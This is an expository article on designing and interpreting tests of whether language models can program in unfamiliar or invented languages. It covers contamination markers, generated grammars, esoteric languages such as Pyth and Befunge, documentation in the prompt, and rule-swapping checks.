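Some testers add a marker, often called a canary string, to everything they publish. It is a unique sequence of characters that tells developers to leave the page out of their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, popularised the method in 2022. But *reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that could reproduce BIG-bench's marker: GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their training data must have included the marker, though it may have come from a blog post about testing rather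 than the test itself.

Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead of the marker. The post argues that this is weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says it is stronger because it also catches copies that have lost their marker. Both methods would be useful for a custom language. Searching for the questions could miss a page that contains only the language's manual, but a marker in the manual would catch it. Neither method stops a developer who wants a higher score. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) makes this point about markers.

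A marker can also reveal a leak after it has happened. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same marker in its public files and in every private task, and searches models' answers for exact and near matches. A model that produces the marker may have trained only on the public files, which almost any developer can download. If its developers never had access to the public files, the private tasks have leaked. A separate marker for the private tasks would give clearer evidence.

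Testers can generate a new language whenever they need one, instead of protecting an existing one. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this with grammars, the rules that determine which strings of symbols a language allows. Their software invents symbols and combines them into rules at random, and the model must decide whether a given string obeys the rules. There are so many possible combinations that the chance of drawing one from the training data is, in their words, "vanishingly small". They released a set of 200 grammars and the generator, so anyone can replace the set if it ends up in training data. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs* uses the same approach with another family of simple formal languages. However, models in RELIC only judge whether strings are allowed, so they can do well without writing a program.

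*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) generates languages for steering a robot around a grid. Its template combines one of three styles of punctuation with a set of keywords, which may be ordinary words or random strings. A loop might start with `loop` in one language and `v_xkqm` in another. Each language looks new, but the ideas behind its commands stay the same, since the robot can always move, turn, pick things up, repeat instructions and test conditions.

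*CFLBENCH*, by Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues, varies the behaviour instead. Its 19 small languages share a vocabulary similar to machine code but differ in control flow, the rules that decide which instruction runs next. This makes it harder for a model to rely on how an instruction usually works. But the set of languages is fixed, and the researchers have released the tasks and interpreters, so these languages can become familiar too.

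A public generator can supply unlimited new languages, but a developer can also run it to make training data. The model would then have practised on many languages from the same template, even though the next one would still be new. In the FORM experiment, which used a single language, Qwen3-8B trained on 2,465 fully specified calculations and got 96.1% of new ones right, but only 29% of its programs for the looser Instruct-100 tasks ran. High scores on languages from a familiar template may likewise be poor evidence of how well a model handles other languages.

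Keeping the generator secret would prevent this, but outsiders then couldn't check the results. The private language that CaseysEvals uses has the same drawback. The published sample problem has the example program and the list of symbols blacked out, so readers can't tell whether the example gives a model enough to work with. They can't check the interpreter for bugs either. A tester using generated languages can avoid some of these problems by publishing the template, drawing new languages for each round, and releasing them with the models' answers after the round. Other researchers can then check the scores, although the next round's languages may be easier or harder.

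## Choosing how far the language departs from known ones

A language that is absent from a model's training data can still be easy for the model if it closely resembles one in that data. The designer might only rename Python's functions, or might go further and change the order of symbols in an expression or replace variables with a tape of memory cells. Each change makes knowledge of Python less useful, but it also changes what the test measures.

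*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) tested models on four existing languages, some much closer to Python than others. The table shows how each language adds 2 and 1.

| Language | Adding 2 and 1 | Main difference from Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `print(2+1)` | |
| Minipy | `p(2+1)` | Shorter names |
| Pyth | `+2 1` | One-character names and a different grammar |
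| Rhokell | `(add (s (s (z))) (s (z)))`, plus two rules that define `add` | Programs are lists of rewriting rules |
| 0815 | `<:2:x<:1:+%` | Three registers and a queue, with all numbers in hexadecimal |

### New words

Minipy changes only Python's names. The *Minipy* page on Esolang, a wiki about esoteric languages, describes it as Python with a list of definitions added to the start of every program, such as `p` for `print` and `l` for `len`. A model that knows Python only has to look up the names, though some are easy to guess wrongly. For example, `i` stands for `input`, while `int` is `t`. The list first defines `e` as `eval` but later redefines it as a function that raises an error, so a model that stops reading at the first definition will misuse it.

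Minipy is Python underneath, so ordinary Python programs also run in it. A model could ignore the documentation and pass a Minipy test by writing ordinary Python, unless the tester forbids Python's long names.

A designer can also make the words easier to guess, as with Anka's English-like keywords, or harder to guess, by using meaningless strings or giving a familiar symbol a new meaning. A reused symbol also requires the model to override the meaning it learned.

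### New grammar

Pyth also changes the syntax by putting each operator before its operands. Every operator takes a fixed number of operands, so programs rarely need brackets. `*+1 2 3` means (1 + 2) × 3, which is 9, and `+1*2 3` means 1 + 2 × 3, which is 7. *More Details About Pyth*, part of the Pyth documentation, gives the example of someone typing `2+2` out of habit. Pyth prints the first 2 as a complete result, then stops with an error because the + has only one number after it.

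One missing operand shifts all the later ones, so a small slip can ruin a program whose method is right.

If a language has both new words and new grammar, a low score could come from either. Li and colleagues vary the two separately in their robot languages. One of their three styles uses words such as `do` and `end`, another uses braces and semicolons as in C, and the third uses nested brackets with the operator first, as in Lisp. If scores fall only when the words are random strings, the vocabulary is the problem. If they fall only with the Lisp style, the model probably depends on punctuation it has seen more often.

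### A new model of computation

Rhokell and 0815 depart further from known languages, because replacing Python's symbols one at a time doesn't produce a working program. Esolang's *rhokell* describes a language without data types, in which a program is a list of rules for replacing one expression with another. Its example of addition represents 2 as `(s (s (z)))`, where `z` is zero and each `s` adds one. The rule `(add (z) y) = (y)` makes zero plus y equal to y. The rule `(add (s x) y) = (s (add x y))` moves one `s` outside the sum. To add 2 and 1, the interpreter applies the second rule twice and the first rule once, which gives `(s (s (s (z))))`, or 3.

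An 0815 program works with three registers, slots that hold one number each. The program in the table puts 2 into register X, swaps it into Y, puts 1 into X, adds X and Y into register Z, and prints Z. According to Esolang's *0815*, a program can write to X but not read it, and can read Z but not write to it directly. Longer calculations also need a queue, where the program stores numbers at the back and takes them out at the front. A programmer who wants to reuse a number therefore has to keep track of where it currently is, whereas in Python they can use its name.

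This kind of language tests whether a model can find a new method, so the test is harder to pass by translating from a familiar language. However, a less familiar execution model does not always make the test harder. Of the five languages that Sharma and Chopra used, Befunge-98 looks among the furthest from Python, since symbols such as `>` and `v` set the direction in which the interpreter moves through a grid of code. Yet with feedback from the interpreter, GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 20 easiest problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck. It solved none of the harder problems in either language.

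Part of the reason may be that easy problems hardly need the grid. The one-line Befunge program `&&+.@` reads two numbers, adds them, prints the sum and stops, much like a program in a simple stack language. Brainfuck reads input only one character at a time, so the same program has to turn digits into numbers, add them and turn the sum back into digits. To test whether a model can program on a grid, a tester has to choose problems that need loops or branches.

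### Translation and the Python relatives

Wang and colleagues tested open and closed models, giving them documentation and a few examples. They also compared ordinary prompts with coding agents. The models wrote some correct programs in these languages but did far worse than similar models do in common ones.

The researchers then tried to improve the results without further training. They had models generate solutions, checked these by hand, and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. With solutions by the model DeepSeek in the prompt, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on a problem set called EsoEval. Accuracy in Minipy rose from 51% to 65% on HumanEval. The starting scores don't show how much harder Pyth is than Minipy, because the two languages were tested on different problems.

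Both gains came in languages built on Python. Rhokell draws on Haskell and a mathematical system called the rho calculus, and 0815 has its own machine, so Sharma and Chopra are wrong to describe all four languages as derived from Python. Pyth does derive from Python, but they attribute the gain on it to "near-identical surface syntax", and Pyth code such as `+2 1` looks nothing like Python. The resemblance is in how Pyth compiles. According to Esolang's *Pyth*, the compiler turns each program into Python in a "nearly one-to-one correspondence".

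A model can still translate by working out a solution in Python and then replacing each operation with its Pyth character. The added examples may have helped with this step by showing what each character does and how its operands are arranged.

The resemblance cannot explain the whole rise, because Pyth was just as close to Python before the researchers added the examples. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to "a few analogous problems", so a model may also have adapted a solution from the prompt without learning much more about Pyth. Adding the same number of examples on unrelated problems would help separate the two explanations. The human checking also matters because it guaranteed that the examples were correct, which a model working alone in a new language could not do without an interpreter.

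In Sharma and Chopra's test, three solved examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. They argue that their languages are too unlike Python for examples to help. However, they chose examples that showed basic loops, input and arithmetic without giving away solutions to the test problems. The two experiments used different examples as well as different languages, so comparing them doesn't show how much the distance from Python matters.

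### Few instructions and strict rules

A small instruction set is quick to document, and every rule can fit in a model's context. But programs get longer, because the model has to build ordinary operations from simpler ones. In Python, `print("H")` prints the letter H. A Brainfuck program first has to store 72, the character code for H, in a memory cell. The program `++++++++[>+++++++++<-]>.` does this by adding 9 to a cell eight times, then prints the letter.

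A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer program. Suppose it gets each instruction right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would write a 20-instruction program correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but a 200-instruction program only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The second score would look like a failure to understand the language, even though the model knows the rules equally well in both cases. Real errors are not independent, but longer programs still fail more often. A larger instruction set makes the programs shorter and the manual longer, so the test depends more on finding the right instruction.

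The designer also decides how strictly the interpreter treats mistakes. Brainfuck interpreters ignore every character that is not a command, so almost any text is a valid program as long as its square brackets match. In 0815, an instruction without its parameter does nothing and produces no error message. Shakespeare, whose programs are written as plays, requires a program to introduce each character before that character speaks.

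These differences affect how models appear to fail. When GPT-5.4 had the documentation but no examples, compile errors made up 15 to 20% of its results in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. In Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda (whose programs combine functions), 70 to 100% of attempts failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra attribute the contrast to how much public code each language has. But by their count, Whitespace has 125 projects on GitHub and Befunge-98 has 86, so the amount of code can't be the only cause.

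The interpreter's strictness probably explains some of the syntax errors. Many of the rejected Whitespace programs contained visible characters, which the usual definition of Whitespace treats as comments but the test's interpreter did not accept. A lenient interpreter would have run more of these programs, and some of the syntax errors would have become wrong answers. A strict interpreter with clear error messages is better for finding out which rules a model has misunderstood.

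### How the model reads the symbols

Unusual text splits into more tokens. When Li and colleagues give a program random keywords, the program becomes longer for the model, and a lower score may partly reflect the extra length. Marinov and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the operators in their test language with symbols that are each a single token, such as € for assignment. Models from different companies split text differently, so a designer who wants to do the same has to check the symbols for every model in the test.

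The way models split text into tokens could make Whitespace harder for them to write. Putting the number 5 on its stack takes three spaces, a tab, a space, another tab and a line break. A model may read several spaces in a row as one token, which makes it harder to produce exactly three. Sharma and Chopra concluded, however, that tokens do not explain why every model scored zero in Whitespace. A designer can avoid the question by using symbols that models can easily tell apart, unless the test should also measure how well models handle awkward characters.

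### Anthropic's hiring test

A language close to Python lets a model succeed by translation, and a very distant one may be too hard for people as well as models. Testers can check whether a test is too hard by giving it to people. Anthropic did this because it needed a test for job applicants. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume (2026), a lead on the company's performance optimisation team, describes how its models repeatedly became too capable for the test.

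Since early 2024, more than 1,000 applicants have taken the test at home, where they may use AI. They have to speed up a slow program for an invented processor, which Hume simulated in Python. In the original version, Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone who kept to the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where that model began to struggle, started a second version from there, and cut the time limit to two hours.

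Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best score anyone had reached in two hours, which was set by an applicant who had relied heavily on Claude 4. The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so lower is better. Opus 4.5 reached about 1,790 cycles in a casual session, roughly level with that applicant, and 1,579 in a two-hour run with more computing power. Without a time limit, the fastest human solution was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved.

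Applicants and models had to learn how the invented processor worked, but this did not hold the model back, because the ways to make a program faster on it were well known. Hume's first replacement had the same weakness. He adapted one of the harder problems from his own work, which involved rearranging data in a processor's memory, to another simulated machine. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he had not thought of. He changed the problem to block the shortcut, but the model still solved it when given longer to think. Hume attributes this to Claude having a lot of relevant training data, since engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many machines.

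For his next attempt, Hume drew on the programming puzzle games made by Zachtronics. In *Shenzhen I/O*, the player spreads a program over several chips, each with room for about ten instructions and only one or two numbers. A clever solution may store information in the position the program has reached instead of in memory. Hume wrote puzzles with a similarly tiny instruction set and scored solutions by how few instructions they used. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried. He then wrote more and had colleagues confirm that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still do better than Claude.

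The comparison with people makes this result more informative than a low model score alone, because it shows that the puzzles are not simply too hard. The result is still rough, since Hume gives no scores and does not say how many colleagues tried the puzzles. He also checked the puzzles against Opus 4.5 while developing them, so they may fit that model's weaknesses better than another model's.

The result also doesn't show that the instruction set was the obstacle. A model might write a correct program in the tiny language and still lose to a person who finds a shorter one. Hume also left out debugging tools on purpose, so applicants have to build their own or get a model to do it. He would need to score correctness and length separately to find out how much the language contributes to the difficulty.

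No score on the puzzles appears to be public for any model later than Opus 4.5. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (30 October 2026) still mentions only that model's failure. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and Hume wondered how long the test would last.

He had to give up realism to move this far from known languages. The original test resembled the team's daily work, while the puzzles resemble almost nothing an engineer does. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work, so the loss of realism may be acceptable for hiring. A less unusual language would be a better test of whether a model can learn a company's in-house language.

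| Design choice | Ability it tests | Confusion it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| New words for old operations | Looking up definitions and using them consistently | The model may guess the words, or write Python if the language still accepts it |
| New meanings for familiar symbols | Setting aside a habit | A model that has learned the rule may still slip back into the habit |
| New grammar | Arranging known operations in a new way | One misplaced symbol can hide a correct method |
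| New model of computation | Finding a method that suits the machine | The problems may be hard even for people who know the language |
| Very few instructions | Building familiar operations from small parts | Programs get longer, so small slips cost more |
| Strict syntax | Following the written rules exactly | Programs may fail before the tester can see whether the method works |
| Random or invisible symbols | Working without familiar cues | Errors may come from how the text splits into tokens |

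## Learning a language from documentation in the prompt

A model tested on a custom language has to learn it from the documentation in the prompt. The documentation's wording, length, and mix of rules and examples all affect the model's score, so a low score can come from poor documentation as well as from a weak model.

### What a specification contains

Documentation for a model usually combines some of the parts below. The right-hand column shows each part for the toy stack language.

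| Part | What it gives the model | In the toy language |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Which programs are allowed | `push_line: "PUSH" INT`, meaning `PUSH` followed by one whole number |
| Rules | What each instruction does | "`MUL` removes the top two numbers and puts their product on the stack" |
| Worked programs | A task with a correct solution | "Print n² + 1", solved by `DUP`, `MUL`, `PUSH 1`, `ADD`, `PRINT` |
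| Source code | How the interpreter carries out an instruction | The lines of Python that run `MUL` |

A grammar covers only syntax. In the robot languages that Li and colleagues generate, one rule is `loop: LOOP INT TIMES LBR stmt+ RBR`. It defines a loop as a keyword, a number, another keyword, and one or more statements in brackets, but doesn't specify that the robot repeats those statements. The prompt contains only the grammar and the task, so the model has to infer the meanings from the names in the grammar.

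Random keywords make this guess only somewhat harder, because the grammar still has readable labels. From `LOOP: "v_takv"`, for example, a model can infer that `v_takv` starts a loop. This may be why ordinary keywords helped so little. MiMo-V2-Flash wrote valid programs for 24.5% of the tasks with ordinary keywords and 21.5% with random ones, a difference of six tasks in 200. Changing the punctuation to Lisp-style brackets had a larger effect, lowering the figure to 16.0%.

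### Rules against examples

A tester can find out which parts of a specification a model uses by running the same tasks with no documentation, with rules only, with examples only, and with both. Rules may help a lot on their own but add nothing to a prompt that already has examples. In the toy language, for example, a solved task that squares a number shows what `DUP` and `MUL` do, so a model could do without the written rules for them.

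Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*. They began with VisProg, a library of 20 functions that a Python program can call to analyse or edit images. The prompt contained one of three things: 20 worked programs, a description of every function, or the functions' source code. On questions about photographs, GPT-4 scored 51.1% with the worked programs, 52.5% with the descriptions and 49.1% with the source code. Weaker models depended more on the format. StarCoder, a model trained mostly on code, scored 32.5% with worked programs and 27.3% with source code, but only 5.3% with descriptions.

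The researchers then tried a whole language, Isabelle, in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The model received an algebra problem with an informal solution in English and had to write the formal proof. The documentation was either a description of 12 keywords or eight worked proofs. Because the models might already know Isabelle, the researchers also ran a version in which random strings replaced the keywords.

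| Documentation | GPT-4, real keywords | GPT-4, random keywords | GPT-3.5, real keywords | GPT-3.5, random keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | | 2.1% | |
| Keyword descriptions | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worked proofs | 39.3% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 9.3% |

GPT-4 did worse with the descriptions than with no documentation at all. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it had probably learned some Isabelle in training. In their prompt for the random-keyword version, they present a new language and tell the model to use only the listed keywords. If the prompt with Isabelle's original keywords had the same instruction, it would have stopped GPT-4 from using anything else it knew about Isabelle.

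The results with random keywords are easier to interpret. GPT-4 proved 44 of the 140 problems when given worked proofs and 11 when given descriptions. But the worked proofs showed the useful pattern of stating an intermediate fact and then calling Sledgehammer, an automatic prover, to fill in the gap. A model could copy this pattern without learning much about the individual keywords. Adding proofs to the descriptions, without the problems they solved, also raised scores, but the gains levelled off after five to seven proofs.

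These models are now old, and most later research on rules and examples is about translation between human languages. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) ran the full four-way comparison on Kalamang, a recently documented language absent from the models' training data. They split a grammar book into its translated example sentences and its grammatical explanations, then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one part, both or neither. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the text matches a reference translation.

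| In the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations helped on their own, but adding them to the examples did not improve Gemini's translations into English. It improved translations into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues think this gain came from extra Kalamang words in the explanations, since scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. When they laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word translation under each sentence, the examples alone scored within a point of the whole book.

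A grammar book made Gemini worse at translating from English into Guarani, a language it already knew to some extent. Gemini scored 26.6 with no documentation and 22.2 with the whole book. As with GPT-4 and Isabelle, the documentation seems to have interfered with what the model already knew.

A newer experiment also found that grammar passages mattered least. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate using dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, then repeated the training with one kind of help removed each time. Translation into Kalamang, which was not among the training languages, scored 34.6 with everything, 33.2 without the grammar, 27.3 without the example sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary. These scores are on the same 0-to-100 scale but use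 a slightly different measure. Each prompt had only two raw excerpts from a grammar book, so a well-organised set of rules might have helped more. Šnajdr and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models learned something from grammar descriptions of constructed languages but struggled with the more complex features.

Documentation seems to help most with what a model can't guess. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models vocabulary for invented languages. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores by an average of 9.8 points when the words were made up from scratch and 5.1 points when they came from natural languages. A model can often guess that *dignitate* in Interlingua means "dignity", but it has no such clue in Kotava, where the word for "free" is *nuyaf*.

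Rules may still be useful in a programming test. Kalamang has thousands of words to learn, while a custom programming language may have only a few instructions. Translation scoring also gives credit for the right words in the wrong order, whereas a single misplaced symbol can make a program fail.

In programming, the evidence on whether examples help is mixed. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested models on less common code libraries and found that example code was the most useful part of the documentation. But in the robot languages, extra examples made no clear difference. MiMo-V2-Flash wrote valid programs for 21.5% of tasks with the grammar alone, and for 20.0%, 20.5% and 21.0% with one, two and five examples. These programs had up to ten levels of nested loops and conditions. The model often lost track of the nesting, which a few examples would do little to prevent. It did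 much better when it reasoned step by step before answering, which raised the share of valid programs from 9.5% to 42.0% on tasks with only two levels of nesting.

### Anka: a guide of 100 lines

Anka is the best-known case of a model doing well in a new programming language after reading a short guide. Al Mazrouei designed it to prevent mistakes that models make in Python. Each operation has only one form, every intermediate result needs a name, and the program consists of labelled steps. One step might look like this:

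```
STEP filter_large:
  FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders
```

The prompt contained a guide of about 100 lines, a task and a description of the table. Claude 3.5 Haiku tried each task ten times, and a task counted as solved if at least half the attempts gave the correct output. The model's programs were syntactically valid 99.9% of the time. It solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python.

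Al Mazrouei describes the benchmark as having 100 tasks, but the table of results omits the 20 he designed to trigger common errors. The overall scores match an average over the other 80, so they leave out the group that was probably the hardest.

| Category | Tasks | Anka | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| Finance | 20 | 90% | 85% |
| Aggregate | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Filter | 10 | 96.7% | 100% |
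| Map | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Strings | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Common errors | 20 | Not reported | Not reported |

The 96.7% for filtering is also odd, because ten tasks that each count as solved or unsolved can only give a multiple of 10%. It would make sense as an average over three runs (29 out of 30), but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

Anka's entire advantage over Python comes from the multi-step category, where it leads by 40 percentage points. On the other 70 tasks, Anka averages 95.2% and Python 95.7%. The 40-point lead amounts to four tasks out of ten, too few for a sign test to rule out chance. GPT-4o-mini also did better in Anka on the multi-step tasks, by 86.7% to 60%. This somewhat supports the idea that Anka helps with multi-step work, but it comes from the same ten tasks.

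The prompts were also unequal, because the Anka prompt explained the language, while the Python prompt relied on what the model had learned in training about pandas, the usual Python library for tables. Al Mazrouei found that 42% of the errors in failed Python programs came from reusing a variable name and overwriting an earlier result. An instruction to give every result a new name might have prevented many of these errors. Testing Python with that instruction would show whether Anka's advantage comes from the language or from the advice built into it.

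It is also unclear how much the model learned from the guide, because Anka closely resembles SQL, the standard language for databases. The filter above is `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE amount > 1000` in SQL, and Anka also borrows terms such as `JOIN`, `UNION`, `DISTINCT` and `SUM(amount) AS total`. A model that knows SQL mostly has to learn a new arrangement of familiar words. The paper gives no score without the guide for comparison.

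The 99.9% result is still useful. A small model followed a short guide and made almost no syntax errors, which shows that an unfamiliar language can be easy when its designer chooses words a model can guess and gives each operation only one form.

### Cangjie: searching the manual

A language made for real work comes with a much longer manual. For Cangjie-bench, Shen and colleagues divided the official documentation into sections and let models look up what they needed. They compared four ways of working:

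- **No documentation.** The model sees only the task.
- **One retrieval.** The model writes up to five search queries, receives the best-matching passages and writes the program.
- **Repeated retrieval.** The model can search again, for up to five rounds, before it writes the program.
- **Agent.** The model has up to 15 turns, in which it can search the manual, browse its table of contents, look up a data type, run code and try its solution on some public tests.

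A separate set of private tests decides the score. The table gives the results for 155 tasks adapted from HumanEval.

| Model | No documentation | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest scores, but repeated retrieval improved its score by 21 percentage points, compared with 45 for Qwen3-Max. Claude was already much better at Cangjie, so its final score is weaker evidence of learning from the manual.

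In one agent run, for example, Qwen3-Max first searched for how to split a string and convert text to a number. It then tried to open a section under the wrong path, got nothing back, and used the table of contents to find the right one. It ran the number conversion separately before writing the whole solution. The first full version failed because the model mishandled Cangjie's way of representing a value that may be missing, and a later version lacked an import statement. After another search, the model solved the task on turn 12.

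Only the agent could run code, so its lead over repeated retrieval doesn't show that it read the manual better. Shen and colleagues investigated this by removing tools one at a time from an agent running on Qwen3-Max.

| Version | Solved | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 73.6% | 80.7% |
| Without the table of contents | 65.8% | 71.0% |
| Without type lookup | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| Without search | 53.6% | 60.0% |
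| Without running code | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| Repeated retrieval, for comparison | 52.9% | 57.4% |

When it couldn't run code, the agent solved 83 tasks, one more than repeated retrieval. Its better tools for reading the manual therefore helped very little unless it could also test what it had read. But the agent also fell to 83 tasks when it could run code but not search. It needed both abilities, so the 20-point gain can't be divided between them. The turn limit contributed to the drop without search, because the agent found information more slowly and often ran out of turns.

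The benchmark's repair tasks, which give the model a Cangjie program that compiles but contains one bug, offer indirect evidence about learning from examples. With no documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 18 of the 32 programs and Qwen3-Max fixed 20, although both could write hardly any Cangjie unaided. Retrieving from the manual once didn't raise either number. The faulty program already showed most of the syntax the models needed. Repair also requires much less new code than writing a program, so this isn't a clean comparison of examples with rules.

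Having the model look things up is not always better than putting everything in the prompt. The materials in CL-bench, Dou and colleagues' test of learning from new information, average 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve alternative methods on it and found that they gained little over giving the model the full text.

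### Separating reading from programming

A score in a custom-language test depends on how well the model understood the specification, how clear and complete the specification was, and how well the model can program. The tester usually sees only their combined effect.

Shen and colleagues recorded which Cangjie programs compiled, which partly separates language errors from failures to solve the task. With repeated retrieval, Qwen3-Max wrote 89 programs that compiled, of which 82 were correct. As an agent, it wrote 125 that compiled, of which 114 were correct. Just over 90% of the programs that compiled were correct in both cases, so most failures were problems with the language, and the agent did better mainly because more of its programs compiled. This is to be expected, since HumanEval tasks are short and easy for these models in Python.

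Programs written in FORM, the physics language, often ran but gave the wrong answer. With the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide in the prompt, GLM-5.3 solved 67.8% of 664 precisely described calculations. On the looser Instruct-100 tasks, 65% of its programs ran, but only five of the 89 that Chargeishvili could check matched the reference answer. Many of these tasks were badly described. One involved replacing some patterns with "simpler expressions" but didn't include the replacement rules. The guide was the same for both sets, so failure to learn FORM from it can't fully explain the low score on Instruct-100.

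In the robot languages, the kind of task mattered a lot even though every description was precise. MiniMax M2.1 wrote valid programs 91.5% of the time when it only had to bring the robot to a given position, but only 8.5% of the time when it had to translate long nested instructions exactly. The model could write valid code from this kind of grammar, but it couldn't keep a long program in order.

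The simplest check for the cause of a low score is to ask the model about single rules. For the toy language, a tester could ask what `MUL` leaves on a stack that holds 2 and 5. PLSemanticsBench includes a separate check of rule comprehension, and Li and colleagues ask models whether a given program obeys the grammar. GPT-5.2 answered 75% of the grammar questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. If a model correctly answers questions about every rule a task needs and still fails the task, the problem is probably in the programming. But MiniMax M2.1 could write valid programs and still got only 41% of the grammar questions right. A poor score on the questions may therefore reflect the difficulty of checking a long program rather than ignorance of the rules.

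A second check is to **rewrite the specification** without changing the language. The tester can rephrase the rules, reorder them, or pad the document with accurate but irrelevant material. If the score changes a lot, it depends heavily on how the specification is written. A ranking of models based on one version would then be unreliable, since that version might suit some models better than others.

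**Leaving out a rule on purpose** also helps. Suppose the tester removes every mention of `DUP` from the toy specification, including in the worked programs. A model that learns only from the document should fail tasks that need `DUP` and do as well as before on the others. If it uses `DUP` anyway, it probably remembers the instruction from Forth. If its score on the other tasks changes, the edit may have changed something the tester didn't intend.

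Removing all the documentation can also show how much it contributes to the results. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes Autogrammar, a system that uses a language model to work out the grammar of a DSL. When the researchers removed every step that relied on documentation, the grammars for two of three languages did not get significantly worse. For the third, precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.975.

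Finally, the tester can **check the specification itself**. Patel and colleagues did this for function descriptions that GPT-4 had written. They gave GPT-4 only the description, asked it to write the function, and ran the result on the original test cases. For a custom language, someone could similarly write a new interpreter from the specification alone, and the tester could run the same programs on it and the original. Wherever the outputs differ, either the new interpreter has a bug or the specification is wrong or unclear.

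## Whether models follow the written rules or their habits

A model can get a custom-language task right without using the specification. In the toy stack language, `ADD` adds and `MUL` multiplies, as their names suggest. A model that correctly answers 10 for the n² + 1 program may have followed the written rules or relied on what such words usually mean. Both approaches give the same answers on more tasks of this kind, so to tell them apart, the tester has to write rules that contradict the usual meanings.

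### Making the rules and the habit disagree

Suppose the specification now states that `ADD` multiplies the top two numbers and `MUL` adds them. The program itself stays the same.

| Instruction | Stack under the original rules | Stack with `ADD` and `MUL` exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| `PUSH 3` | 3 | 3 |
| `DUP` | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| `MUL` | 9 | 6 |
| `PUSH 1` | 9, 1 | 6, 1 |
| `ADD` | 10 | 6 |
| `PRINT` | prints 10 | prints 6 |

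A wrong answer can also show which new rule the model failed to apply. A model that applies neither answers 10. If it applies only the new rule for `MUL`, it gets 3 + 3 = 6 and then 6 + 1 = 7. If it applies only the new rule for `ADD`, it gets 3 × 3 = 9 and then 9 × 1 = 9.

Some programs give the same output under the written rules and the usual ones, so they can't show which rules a model followed. For example, `PUSH 2`, `DUP`, `MUL`, `PRINT` prints 4 whether `MUL` adds or multiplies. A tester can run each program under both sets of rules and discard those that give the same output.

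The tester can also rename the instructions without exchanging their meanings. If `MUL` becomes `TRIB` and `ADD` becomes `VOK`, the program still prints 10. The model then has no habit to suppress, but it has to look up what each word does. This version is easier to pass by guessing, since the program still does something familiar. In a loop that ends with `i = i ★ 1`, for example, most programmers would guess that ★ means addition. Comparing results on the two versions helps to separate errors caused by unfamiliar symbols from errors caused by a conflicting habit.

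In a language with loops, swapping the meanings of < and > without changing the program may make a loop stop at once or run forever, so the new task may be shorter or longer than the old one. The tester can avoid this by swapping the symbols in the program as well. In the toy language, `PUSH 3`, `DUP`, `ADD`, `PUSH 1`, `MUL`, `PRINT` prints 10 when `ADD` and `MUL` swap meanings, but a model that follows its habits answers 6.

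Such conflicts also come up in ordinary programming. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of Python, which lets programmers redefine + for their own types of object, so that adding 10 and 3 can give 7.

### PLSemanticsBench and its rules

PLSemanticsBench (Thimmaiah et al., ICML 2026) applies both kinds of change to C*, a small part of C with whole-number variables, arithmetic, conditions and `while` loops, but no functions or lists. The prompt contains the complete rules of the language in one of two formal notations. One, small-step semantics, breaks a program's execution into the smallest possible steps and needs 78 rules. The other, from a tool called the K framework, takes larger steps and needs 36.

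The small-step rule for addition looks like this:

```
      v3 = v1 + v2
------------------------
⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩  →  v3
```

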